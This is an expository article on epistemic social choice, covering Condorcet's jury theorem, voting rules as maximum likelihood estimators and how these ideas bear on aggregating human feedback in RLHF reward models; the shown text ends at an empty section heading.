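# Epistemic social choice in AI alignment: voting as estimation of a correct answer

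## Votes as evidence about a correct answer

Epistemic social choice studies voting rules as methods for finding a correct answer that exists independently of the votes. It is a branch of social choice theory, the study of procedures for turning many people's opinions into a single decision. The more familiar branch, preference aggregation, combines what people want into a collective choice without assuming that one answer is correct. Ballots look the same in both branches, but the epistemic branch treats a vote as evidence about the correct answer rather than as a preference, so it judges voting rules by a different standard.

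Suppose five programmers vote on whether a piece of code is correct, meaning that it returns a sorted list for every possible input. The answer doesn't depend on what they believe, so a programmer who votes the wrong way has made a mistake. If they then vote on where to eat, a programmer who votes for noodles is expressing a preference, and she hasn't made a mistake even if the others outvote her.

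Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. In the first, which fits the vote about dinner, preferences are idiosyncratic, and voting aims to find a compromise that makes the group as well off as possible overall. In the second, which fits the vote about code, some options are better than others regardless of anyone's opinion, and votes are noisy estimates of that quality. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls these views "relativist" and "rationalist". The eighteenth-century founders of voting theory were rationalists, but most modern social choice theorists have been relativists.

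The choice between the views matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model to produce outputs that human judges prefer. Developers fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to the judges' comparisons of outputs. Researchers disagree about whether judges are estimating quality or expressing taste when they compare outputs, and the answer determines what the reward model's scores measure.

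Sorting questions into the two kinds is harder than the examples suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the epistemic view requires only a procedure-independent standard, a standard of correctness that does not depend on how the group decides. Logical and empirical questions have one, judgments of taste may well lack one, and philosophers disagree about moral judgments. Often, though, the difficulty is that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election could be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and these questions have different correct answers. Even the choice of dinner has a correct answer if the question is "Which restaurant would the five of us enjoy most, on average?" A programmer could get that wrong by, for instance, forgetting a colleague's shellfish allergy.

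### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of the epistemic view goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher who published an essay on probability and majority decisions in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority vote, under four assumptions:

- There are two options, and exactly one of them is correct.
- The votes are independent: given the correct answer, one voter's mistake makes another voter's mistake neither more nor less likely.
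- All voters have the same competence, which is the probability p that a voter judges the question correctly.
- That competence is above 1/2.

Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer than a smaller one (both of odd size, to rule out ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, sets out the calculation. A majority of n voters is correct when at least (n + 1)/2 of them vote correctly. The chance that exactly h of them do so is C(n, h), the number of ways to pick h voters out of n, times p^h (1 − p)^(n − h). Adding up the cases in which the correct side wins gives the probability of a correct majority:

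P(n) = Σ C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This rises to about 0.75 with 11 such voters and about 0.98 with 101. The probability rises far more slowly when each voter is only slightly better than a coin toss. If each is right 51 percent of the time, the majority among 101 voters is right with probability of about 0.58.

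Why do extra voters help at all? Grossi's proof adds two voters to an odd-sized group and looks at when they can change the result. They can do so only if the original group divided by a single vote. Two correct newcomers then rescue a narrow wrong majority, and two mistaken newcomers spoil a narrow correct one. Rescues are p/(1 − p) times as likely as spoilings, which at p = 0.6 makes them one and a half times as likely. The net gain from the two extra voters is

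(2p − 1) × C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2).

Going from one voter to three at p = 0.6 raises the probability of a correct majority by 0.2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.048, from 0.6 to 0.648. The claim about very large groups follows more simply from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, which is a majority if p is above 1/2.

When competence p falls below 1/2, the factor (2p − 1) becomes negative, and each additional pair of voters makes a correct majority less likely. At p = 0.4, the probability of a correct majority is 0.352 with three voters, about 0.25 with eleven, and about 0.02 with 101.

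A voter's competence depends on the kind of question. A programmer might judge 80 percent of all code correctly and still be wrong most of the time about one subtle type of bug that resembles good practice. On code with that bug, adding more programmers of the same sort makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A count of 60 votes to 40 doesn't reveal the problem, since voters who are good at the question and voters who are bad at it can both produce it.

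The independence assumption is just as demanding. Even when secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, voters who have read the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, and such correlated errors can remove much of the benefit of having more voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are nearly infallible, and suggests treating any theorem that implies it as an argument against the theorem's premises. Weaker assumptions are enough to support the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

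### Reading a particular result

The jury theorem gives the probability, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be correct. Once the votes are counted, the useful quantity is the probability that this majority is correct, given those votes.

Young considers 100 voters, each right 60 percent of the time, who split 55 to 45 in favour of option a over option b. If a is correct, 55 voters were right and 45 were wrong, and if b is correct, the reverse is true. The observed split is therefore (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as probable if a is correct as if b is. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the answer that makes the observed votes most probable, and with two options and equally competent voters it always picks the majority side. If a and b were equally plausible before the vote, the probability that a is correct is now about 0.983.

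The exponent 10 is the difference between 55 and 45. Neither the size of the electorate nor the percentage appears anywhere in the result, a point that List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, develops. For two equally plausible options and a margin of m votes, the probability that the majority is right is

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m).

A vote of 507 to 493 is therefore stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. At p = 0.6, the probability that the majority is correct is about 0.997 for the first vote and 0.992 for the second.

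The formula takes the voters' competence, p, as known, but a close vote in a large group is a reason to think that p is lower than assumed. If a thousand independent voters each had a competence of 0.6, about 600 of them should have voted correctly. A result of 507 to 493 is about six standard deviations from that, so it is sensible to doubt the figure of 0.6. If competence were only 0.507, the same margin of 14 would give the majority a probability of about 0.6 of being right.

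List adds two conditions. First, the probability that an option is correct depends on how plausible it was before the vote. If a had only a one in ten chance of being correct beforehand, the 55 to 45 result would raise it to about 0.87, well below 0.983. Second, voters must be equally good at recognising either answer. If jurors spot guilt more easily than innocence, the probability no longer depends on the margin alone.

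### Voters of unequal competence

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share an objective but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. According to Young, their solution is a weighted majority in which the vote of a person with competence p has weight log(p/(1 − p)).

The same reasoning about odds explains the formula. An independent vote from someone with competence p multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen option by p/(1 − p). Multiplying these factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so the natural weight for each vote is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A voter who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five of the weaker voters who agree multiply the odds by about 7.6, and six by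 about 11.4, so the stronger voter outweighs five of them but not six.

Young gives the example of a five-member central bank committee that must judge whether inflation will exceed the target unless the bank raises interest rates. Two members have been right 90 percent of the time and the other three 60 percent of the time. Under the best weights, the two more accurate members decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

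The weighted vote is correct about 92.7 percent of the time. An equal vote among all five members is correct only 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than letting one of the strong members decide alone. Adding weaker judges to a group can lower its accuracy if everyone's vote counts the same, even though each of them is better than a coin toss. With the right weights, their votes still improve accuracy.

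A voter with competence of exactly 1/2 gets a weight of zero. Below 1/2 the weight is negative, so the group should count the vote for the other side. On a yes-or-no question, a voter who is wrong 90 percent of the time is as useful as one who is right 90 percent of the time, provided the group knows which is which.

That condition is demanding, because the weights require an estimate of each voter's competence. The estimate usually comes from the voter's record on questions whose answers later became known. The formula as given also assumes that both answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes and that both kinds of error are equally serious.

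If votes are treated as evidence about a correct answer, giving each person one equal vote assumes that everyone is equally competent. When the aim is a fair compromise, equal votes instead express the equal standing of the people concerned. A weight of log(p/(1 − p)) then has no meaning, because there is no correct answer, and nobody should get extra votes for being a better judge of what the others ought to want.

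### Disagreement among good judges

Condorcet's model shows why persistent disagreement is weak evidence that a question has no correct answer. Even when a question has a definite answer and every voter is competent, independent voters will disagree, because each is sometimes wrong and they are not all wrong at the same time.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often this happens. They imagined a person who puts the same yes-or-no question to several AI models, each independently correct with probability p, and they counted the panel as visibly split when at least two votes fell on each side. Writing K for the number of advisers and q for 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

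1 − q^(K − 1)(Kp + q) − p^(K − 1)(Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms cover the outcomes in which everyone agrees or a single adviser dissents. With 20 advisers at p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet the panel visibly splits, with at least two dissenters, about 61 percent of the time. This is because 20 advisers who each err one time in ten produce two wrong votes on average.

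Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a visible split more likely, and Sasahara and colleagues compared how quickly each probability approaches 1. When each adviser's probability of being correct, p, is at least 0.8, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. When p is below 0.8, the split eventually becomes more likely, first at 14 advisers for p = 0.7 and at six for p = 0.6. A panel can be both split and correct, and usually is. As the panel grows, the share of dissenting votes approaches 1 − p, so a large group of judges who are each 70 percent accurate should produce a permanent minority of 30 percent.

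A narrow split should still lower confidence in the majority's answer. If fourteen advisers are each correct with probability p = 0.7, their majority is correct with probability 0.938. Once the person sees that they divided 8 to 6, the probability drops to 0.845, matching the margin formula for a lead of two votes. Whether a correct answer exists at all is a separate question, which the size of the split doesn't settle.

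The pattern of votes cannot show whether a question has a correct answer. Twenty people choosing between noodles and pizza can split 18 to 2, and so can twenty reviewers checking a piece of code. The split also cannot show whether the voters are usually right, because the formula gives the same value when p and q are swapped. Advisers who are right 30 percent of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are right 70 percent of the time.

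Majority voting can fail even when votes are fully independent. If a developer samples many answers to one question from a single unchanged AI model, with the same prompt and settings, the samples are independent and equally likely to be correct. If that likelihood is below 1/2, taking more samples and following the majority makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Sasahara and colleagues confine their method to questions with a ground truth, such as whether two drugs interact. Whether a policy is fair typically has no ground truth, and a system that presents a single reconciled answer to that question may hide legitimate disagreement from its users. Sasahara and colleagues regard the choice of which questions qualify as a governance decision that an AI system should not make alone.

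## How assumptions about voters' errors determine the voting rule

With two options, a voter can make only one kind of mistake, and the majority's choice is the best estimate whenever competence is above 1/2. With three or more, voters can make different kinds of mistakes, such as swapping two options of nearly equal quality or ranking the best option last. A noise model of these errors specifies the probability of each possible vote, given the correct answer.

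Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the answer that makes the votes most probable. Applied to a noise model, which describes how voters make errors, it produces a voting rule. Different noise models lead to different rules, so people who agree that votes are evidence can still disagree about how to count them.

### Pairwise errors and the Kemeny rule

Condorcet assumed that voters compare options two at a time, and that each comparison is independently correct with the same probability p, above 1/2. If a voter's comparisons form a cycle, such as a above b, b above c and c above a, the voter starts again. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. Condorcet solved it for three options, but his account of more than three was obscure. Young (1988) reconstructed the general solution in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*.

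One of Young's examples has 13 voters and three options. From best to worst, six voters rank them abc, five bca and two cab. Majority voting produces a cycle: a beats b by 8 to 5, b beats c by 11 to 2, and c beats a by 7 to 6.

The ballots contain 39 pairwise votes, three from each voter. If abc is the true ranking, 25 of these votes are correct (8 for a over b, 11 for b over c and 6 for a over c) and the other 14 are mistakes, so the likelihood of abc is proportional to p^25 (1 − p)^14. The table gives the number of correct votes under each of the six rankings, along with the probability that the ranking is true if p = 0.6 and all six were equally plausible before the vote.

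| Ranking | Pairwise votes that agree | Probability at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 25 | 0.550 |
| bca | 23 | 0.245 |
| bac | 22 | 0.163 |
| cab | 17 | 0.021 |
| acb | 16 | 0.014 |
| cba | 14 | 0.006 |

The ranking abc comes first for any p above 1/2. If s of the M pairwise votes agree with a ranking, its likelihood is proportional to

p^s (1 − p)^(M − s) = (1 − p)^M × (p/(1 − p))^s.

The factor (1 − p)^M is the same for every ranking, and the other factor grows with s whenever p is above 1/2. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which is the ranking the Kemeny rule chooses. Above 1/2, the value of p affects only how confident we should be in the result. At p = 0.51, abc is still the best estimate, but its probability is only about 0.21, slightly above the 0.17 for a random guess.

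The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959 without assuming that any ranking was correct. He defined the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs they order differently. The rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots, which is a kind of median opinion and also agrees with the most pairwise votes. Someone who thinks voting is about fair compromise can therefore adopt the Kemeny rule too.

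Young also proved that the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that satisfies several standard axioms, such as equal treatment of all voters, and a condition he called local stability. Local stability requires that options next to one another in the collective ranking keep their order if the other options are removed from the ballot.

The Borda rule, which scores an option by how many options each voter ranks below it, violates this condition. In Young's example, 100 voters rank six options. Option a narrowly beats b and c, b beats c by 68 to 32, and all three beat d, e and f. With only a, b and c on the ballot, the Borda rule orders them b, a, c. Adding d, e and f reverses that order to c, a, b, so a strategist could change the winner by nominating weak options. The Kemeny rule orders them a, b, c in both cases.

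### The best ranking and the best single option

A group hiring one candidate or picking one proof needs to identify only the best option, not the whole ranking. Condorcet argued that the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, now called the Condorcet winner, is the most likely to be best. Young showed that it sometimes isn't, even under Condorcet's own noise model.

Suppose 60 voters compare three options, a, b and c. Option c beats both a and b by 31 to 29, so it is the Condorcet winner. Option b beats a by 37 to 23. The Borda scores are 66 for b, 62 for c and 52 for a, so the Borda rule picks b.

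To find the probability that an option is best, add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. Two rankings start with c: cba, which agrees with 99 of the 180 pairwise votes, and cab, which agrees with 85. Two start with b: bca, with 97, and bac, with 95. Writing r for p/(1 − p), the comparison is between

r^99 + r^85 for c, and r^97 + r^95 for b.

The most likely ranking is cba at every p above 1/2, but two fairly likely rankings put b first and only one puts c first. At p = 0.52, b is the best option with probability 0.46 and c with probability 0.39. At p = 0.6, the probabilities are 0.39 for b and 0.61 for c. The two options are equally likely to be best when r^14 + 1 = r^12 + r^10, which happens at p ≈ 0.556.

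The Borda rule picks the option most likely to be best when p is near 1/2. In that case r is only slightly above 1, say 1 + e, and r^s is approximately 1 + se, so the options can be compared by adding the exponents of the two rankings that start with each one. The sums are 192 for b, 184 for c and 164 for a, and each is twice the option's Borda score plus 60. In b's sum, for example, votes for b over a or c count in both rankings, while the votes between a and c count once in each direction and so contribute 60 however the voters split. As p rises, the largest single exponent dominates instead, and the option most likely to be best is the one at the top of the Kemeny ranking. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is always at the top of that ranking.

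A different noise model favours the Borda rule at every p above 1/2. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, describes a version that Young proposed in 1986. Voters rank the best option above any given rival with probability p, but order the remaining options by tossing a coin. The likelihood that an option is best is then proportional to r raised to its Borda score. In the 60-voter case at p = 0.6, this makes b about five times as likely as c to be best, whereas Condorcet's model makes c about one and a half times as likely as b. With the same ballots and the same p, the results differ only because Condorcet's model assumes that voters know something about the order of the inferior options and Young's assumes that they don't.

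### Which common rules are estimators

Conitzer and Sandholm started with existing voting rules and looked for a noise model that would justify each one, rather than deriving a rule from a noise model. They required the votes to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so every voter follows the same noise model. They treated estimating the winner and estimating the full ranking as separate tasks.

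Scoring rules, which award points for each position on a ballot and add them up, pass both tests. Plurality gives a point only for first place, the Borda rule gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, and veto gives a point for every position except last. Any of these rules can be justified as an estimator of the winner by assuming that the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2^score, where the score is the number of points the ballot gives to the truly best option. The probabilities of independent ballots multiply, so their exponents add. The likelihood that an option is best is then proportional to 2 raised to its total score, which makes the option with the most points the most likely to be best.

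With a noise model, we can ask whether a rule's assumptions are plausible. With three options, the plurality version implies that a voter puts the best option first half the time and is equally likely to put it second or last. The Borda version implies probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for first, second and last place. The veto version implies that voters are as likely to put the best option second as first, which is implausible for most judges. Replacing the base of 2 with any other number above 1 would change these probabilities but not the winner.

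Conitzer and Sandholm used a simple lemma to show that certain rules are not maximum likelihood estimators. Suppose a rule gives the same outcome for two separate electorates. If the rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, that outcome maximises the probability of each electorate's votes. The probability of all the votes together is the product of the two probabilities, so the same outcome also maximises that product. A rule that gives a different outcome when the electorates merge therefore cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator for any i.i.d. noise model.

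Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, fails this test for winners. In one electorate of 13, six voters rank the options bac, four abc and three cab. Option c is eliminated, its three votes go to a, and a beats b by 7 to 6. A second electorate has the same ballots with b and c swapped, so a wins again. In the combined electorate, b and c have nine first places each and a has only eight, so a is eliminated first, even though the 26 voters prefer it to each rival by 17 to 9.

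The same rule does qualify as an estimator of the full ranking. The two electorates produce different rankings, abc and acb, so the counterexample doesn't apply. But the noise model that justifies the rule is peculiar. It penalises a ballot for each option ranked above every truly better one, and the penalties are far heavier for worse options. One heavy penalty must outweigh all the lighter ones across the electorate combined, so the gaps between penalties have to grow with the number of voters.

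Conitzer and Sandholm's full classification is as follows.

| Rule | How it orders the options | Estimates the winner? | Estimates the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules (plurality, Borda, veto) | Total points for positions on ballots | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | Reverse order of elimination | No | Yes |
| Hybrids, such as Borda for the winner and Copeland for the rest | One rule for first place, another below it | Yes | No |
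| Bucklin | How far down the ballots an option must look for majority support | No | No |
| Copeland | Head-to-head majority wins minus losses | No | No |
| Maximin | Votes received in its worst head-to-head contest | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle | No | No |

Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that treat all options alike and let a large enough group outweigh a small one, only scoring rules always keep their answer when electorates that agree on it merge. Combined with the lemma, this means that no other rule of this kind can be a maximum likelihood estimator of the winner from i.i.d. votes, as Berker, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025). Pivato found the same connection for voting in general. The score a ballot gives an answer corresponds to the logarithm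 of that ballot's probability if the answer is correct. The Kemeny rule is a scoring rule in this wider sense when the possible answers are whole rankings, because each ballot gives a ranking one point for every pair of options that both order the same way.

The classification applies only when votes are independent given the winner, so it does not conflict with the 60-voter example, where the Condorcet winner was most likely to be the best option at p = 0.6 although no scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner. In that example, the votes are independent given the whole true ranking. Knowing only that c is best leaves the order of a and b uncertain, and because that order affects every ballot, the votes are not independent given the winner.

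If voters' errors don't have to be independent, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator under some noise model. The proof constructs a model that, for each correct answer, assigns zero probability to every combination of ballots from which the rule would pick a different answer. The rule then never errs, but only because the model assumes that voters' mistakes are correlated in a way that never changes the result. Real voters often do make correlated mistakes, so a rule that isn't a maximum likelihood estimator under any i.i.d. noise model may still be a good estimator. Defending such a rule requires a realistic account of how the errors are correlated.

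### When the noise model is wrong

A group does not know which noise model correctly describes its voters' errors. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, therefore asked how many votes a rule needs to recover the true ranking, and whether it still succeeds when voters err differently than assumed.

Under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer votes than the Kemeny rule to recover the correct ranking with a given probability. Several other rules come close, including Copeland and ranked pairs, which are not maximum likelihood estimators for any i.i.d. noise model. All these rules return the ranking formed by the head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities are consistent, so they recover the correct ranking if the majority in each pair prefers the better option. The number of votes that is enough to guarantee this with a given probability grows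 only with the logarithm of the number of options. For a probability of 95 percent, that number is about 1.8 times as large for 40 options as for four.

Plurality does far worse at this task. Under the Mallows model with p = 0.6, each step down the true ranking makes an option only two thirds as likely to appear first on a ballot. With 20 options, the worst one comes first about once in 6,600 ballots and the second worst about once in 4,400. Since plurality ignores everything below first place, it needs thousands of votes to put those two in order. The number of votes plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of options, while the Borda rule, which uses every position, needs a number that grows only polynomially.

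Caragiannis and colleagues then replaced the Mallows model with the much weaker assumption that a ranking is more probable the fewer pairs it orders differently from the true ranking. Given enough votes, the Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs and Bucklin rules and every scoring rule recover the true ranking under any such model. They proved similar results for two other ways of measuring how far a ranking is from the truth.

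With few votes, the choice of rule still matters. Suppose four voters rank the options abc, two bac, three bca and two cab. Head-to-head majorities give the ranking abc, while every scoring rule that rewards higher positions puts b first. More votes would eventually settle the matter if the assumption held, but not if a shared illusion made some wrong ranking more common than the true one, which the assumption rules out.

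### Tests on human votes

In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) compared voting rules on questions with known answers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rank four pictures by their number of dots or four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. They varied the difficulty, for instance by narrowing the gap between successive pictures from nine dots to three. They collected about 3,200 rankings for each task and applied the rules to random groups of ten voters.

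They also simulated votes from standard noise models. In the simulations, plurality was consistently the worst at picking the best option and the Borda rule was nearly always the best. With the human votes, however, the Borda rule was consistently among the worst, and plurality never came last. For full rankings from the human votes, plurality and maximin made noticeably more mistakes than the other methods, as they had in the simulations, but there was no clear winner among Borda, Kemeny and a statistical model of hidden quality scores.

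Differences between voters might explain the puzzle results. Most workers judged the puzzles by eye, while a few wrote programs to solve them, so the votes were far from identically distributed. This explains the dots results less well, because workers on that task seemed to have similar ability and no clever strategy to use. Perhaps people take more care over first place than over the rest of the ranking, which would favour plurality, but the experiment did not test this.

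In the simulations, the Borda rule made the fewest pairwise mistakes at high noise levels when votes came from the Mallows model, even though the Kemeny rule is the maximum likelihood estimator for that model. The Kemeny rule maximises the chance of getting the entire ranking right, so a different rule may be better for a group that would accept a nearly correct ranking.

*Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes* (Procaccia, Shah and Zick, 2015) assumes only that the ballots' average distance from the true ranking is at most t, for example two wrongly ordered pairs per ballot. It assigns no probabilities to the errors and allows them to fall in the worst possible pattern within that limit. Its rule finds every ranking consistent with the limit and returns a ranking whose maximum distance from any of them is as small as possible. The result is always within 2t of the truth. The Kemeny rule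 also meets this guarantee, without knowing t.

On Mao and colleagues' data, the new rule produced more accurate rankings than 11 established rules. In the main comparison, however, it was given the true average error of each set of ballots. The other rules were not given this figure, and nobody would know it in practice. The new rule kept its lead when the figure was moderately too high, but not reliably when it was too low.

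Berker and colleagues use the ballots to choose a voting rule. They split the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule under consideration to both groups, and select the rule whose two rankings agree most closely. On simulated votes from the Mallows model, this method selected the Kemeny rule, and on simulated votes from another standard model, it selected that model's maximum likelihood estimator. In both simulations, the selected rule was also the most accurate.

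The researchers then tried the method on proposals for observing time at the Atacama Large Millimeter Array, a radio telescope. In each of two rounds, more than 1,600 reviewers ranked ten proposals apiece. The Kemeny rule gave notably less consistent rankings than the Borda rule, which suggests that the reviewers' errors did not follow the Mallows model. Part of the gap may be due to computing limits, because finding a Kemeny ranking of so many proposals is hard and the researchers stopped each search after 15 minutes. The proposals also have no known true ranking to check against. If most reviewers undervalued the same unfamiliar kind of project, both halves of the panel would make the same mistake.

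## Human feedback in RLHF: noisy evidence or conflicting preferences

RLHF applies maximum likelihood estimation to human judgments on a large scale. Annotators say which of two or more responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers fit a reward model whose scores make those choices as probable as possible. Developers use the same procedure whether annotators are checking arithmetic or choosing between two tones of voice.

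### Reward modelling as estimation

The standard noise model is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output y a hidden score r(y). An annotator prefers output y to output z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 percent. A gap of 1 raises it to 73 percent, and a gap of 3 to 95 percent. Errors are therefore more common when the outputs are close in quality, whereas Condorcet's noise model gives every comparison the same chance of error.

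Training minimises the logistic loss. Each time an annotator prefers y to z, the loss grows by

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If y scores 1 higher than z, an annotator who prefers y adds 0.31 to the loss and one who prefers z adds 1.31. The scores with the lowest total loss are therefore the maximum likelihood estimate.

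The calculation assumes that a single reward function generates everyone's choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 between two outputs. The best-fitting score gap is about 0.41, whether every annotator wavers and chooses the first output 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent firmly prefer the first output and the rest firmly prefer the second.

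RLHF also differs from an election in what the votes cover. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that voters usually choose from a fixed list, while each annotator sees a tiny sample of the possible outputs. The reward model must also score outputs that nobody has judged, so developers have to generalise from the annotators' judgments as well as aggregate them. Dai and Fleisig say that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalising, and that this is reasonable only if annotators don't meaningfully disagree.

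### Fitting one score to conflicting rankings

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three outputs ABC, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them BCA. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these preferences. The same 60 percent prefer A to both B and C, so B and C would need equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C. The best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Probability under the fitted scores |
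|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets the vote share wrong for every pair but matches each output's average share against the other two, which is 60 percent for A, 70 percent for B and 20 percent for C. These averages are the Borda scores divided by the highest possible score. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A wins both of its head-to-head votes and comes first under the Kemeny rule.

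Halpern and colleagues show that this holds generally if there are unlimited comparisons and every output can have its own score. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in r(y) leaves it unchanged, so its derivative is zero. That derivative is proportional to the average, over randomly drawn rivals z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). Setting it to zero gives

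average of P(y, z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, expressed as y's chance of beating a random rival. The right side rises with r(y) and is the same function for every output, because the rivals come from the same distribution. An output with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in 1929 while working on tournament results.

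Whether B is the wrong winner depends on what the votes represent. If they are noisy estimates of a correct answer, the Borda rule can still pick the correct winner more often than the Kemeny rule, for instance when voters are barely better than chance. If they are preferences, B has some appeal as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Critics object that the Borda rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

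In the same example, adding a paraphrase can also change which output scores highest. Suppose C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Output A beats B by 60 to 40 without C, but adding C to the dataset gives B easy wins that raise its score above A's. This wouldn't happen if the Bradley–Terry model were correct, because the estimates would approach the same hidden scores whichever outputs developers chose to compare. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so the number of paraphrases in a sample can affect the reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, although someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

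Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small error in the scores. In the ideal case, training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 10, the gap of about 0.31 between the scores of B and A becomes a factor of about 21. If the two outputs were equally likely at first, the trained model would produce B about 21 times as often as A, even though 60 percent of annotators prefer A.

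### The case for treating votes as preferences

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that the assumption of a common truth does not fit alignment, because people can legitimately differ in their values and priorities. They propose judging reward learning by axioms instead. One axiom, unanimity, requires that if every annotator prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets the higher reward. When each output's score can vary freely, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies this axiom, because the unanimously preferred output also has the higher Borda score.

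Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every output. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that the fitted model can then score one output above another that every annotator prefers.

In a small version of their construction, outputs vary in detail and politeness. Sixty percent of annotators like detail and value politeness three times as much. The other 40 percent dislike detail and ignore politeness. Output a has 2 units of detail and 1 of politeness, b has 1 of each, and c has none. The first group ranks them abc and the second cba. Annotators therefore split 60 to 40 on every pair, which makes the best-fitting scores equally spaced. The outputs' detail levels are also equally spaced, so the fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and politeness a weight of 0.

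Each output now gets a near-copy with slightly less detail, and the copy of c also gains half as much politeness as it loses in detail. Every annotator prefers this copy to c, the first group because they value the added politeness more than the lost detail, and the second because they prefer less detail. But if the copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted weights hardly change. The reward model still gives detail a positive weight and politeness a weight near zero, so it scores c above the copy that every annotator prefers. Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to richer kinds of reward model.

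Ge and colleagues' alternative builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it picks the output with the most head-to-head majority wins among those the features allow there, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. They present this as a theoretical result and did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that produced fewer violations of unanimity and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

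The reversal in the example depends on two groups having opposed values. If all annotators shared one reward that the features could express, and differed only through Bradley–Terry noise, enough comparisons would recover that reward. The theorem is a strong objection to using the estimator where people want different things, but it does not establish how many RLHF comparisons involve such differences.

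*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose an aggregation rule explicitly rather than inherit one from a loss function. In one of its proposals, a jury of annotators ranks the same set of responses to a prompt. A voting rule combines these rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the result. The choice of rule can change which option comes first. In the paper's example, four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda rule puts C first, ranked pairs puts B first, and instant runoff puts A first.

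Their case rests mainly on fairness and broader acceptance of AI systems. They also expect diverse input to be more accurate on questions of truthfulness, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. This epistemic argument is brief and doesn't show that annotators are competent or that their errors are independent, as the jury theorem requires. The proposal works under either view of voting. A developer who wants estimates could choose a voting rule suited to the annotators' likely errors, and Conitzer and colleagues mention the possibility of giving experienced evaluators more weight.

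### Comparisons with a correct answer

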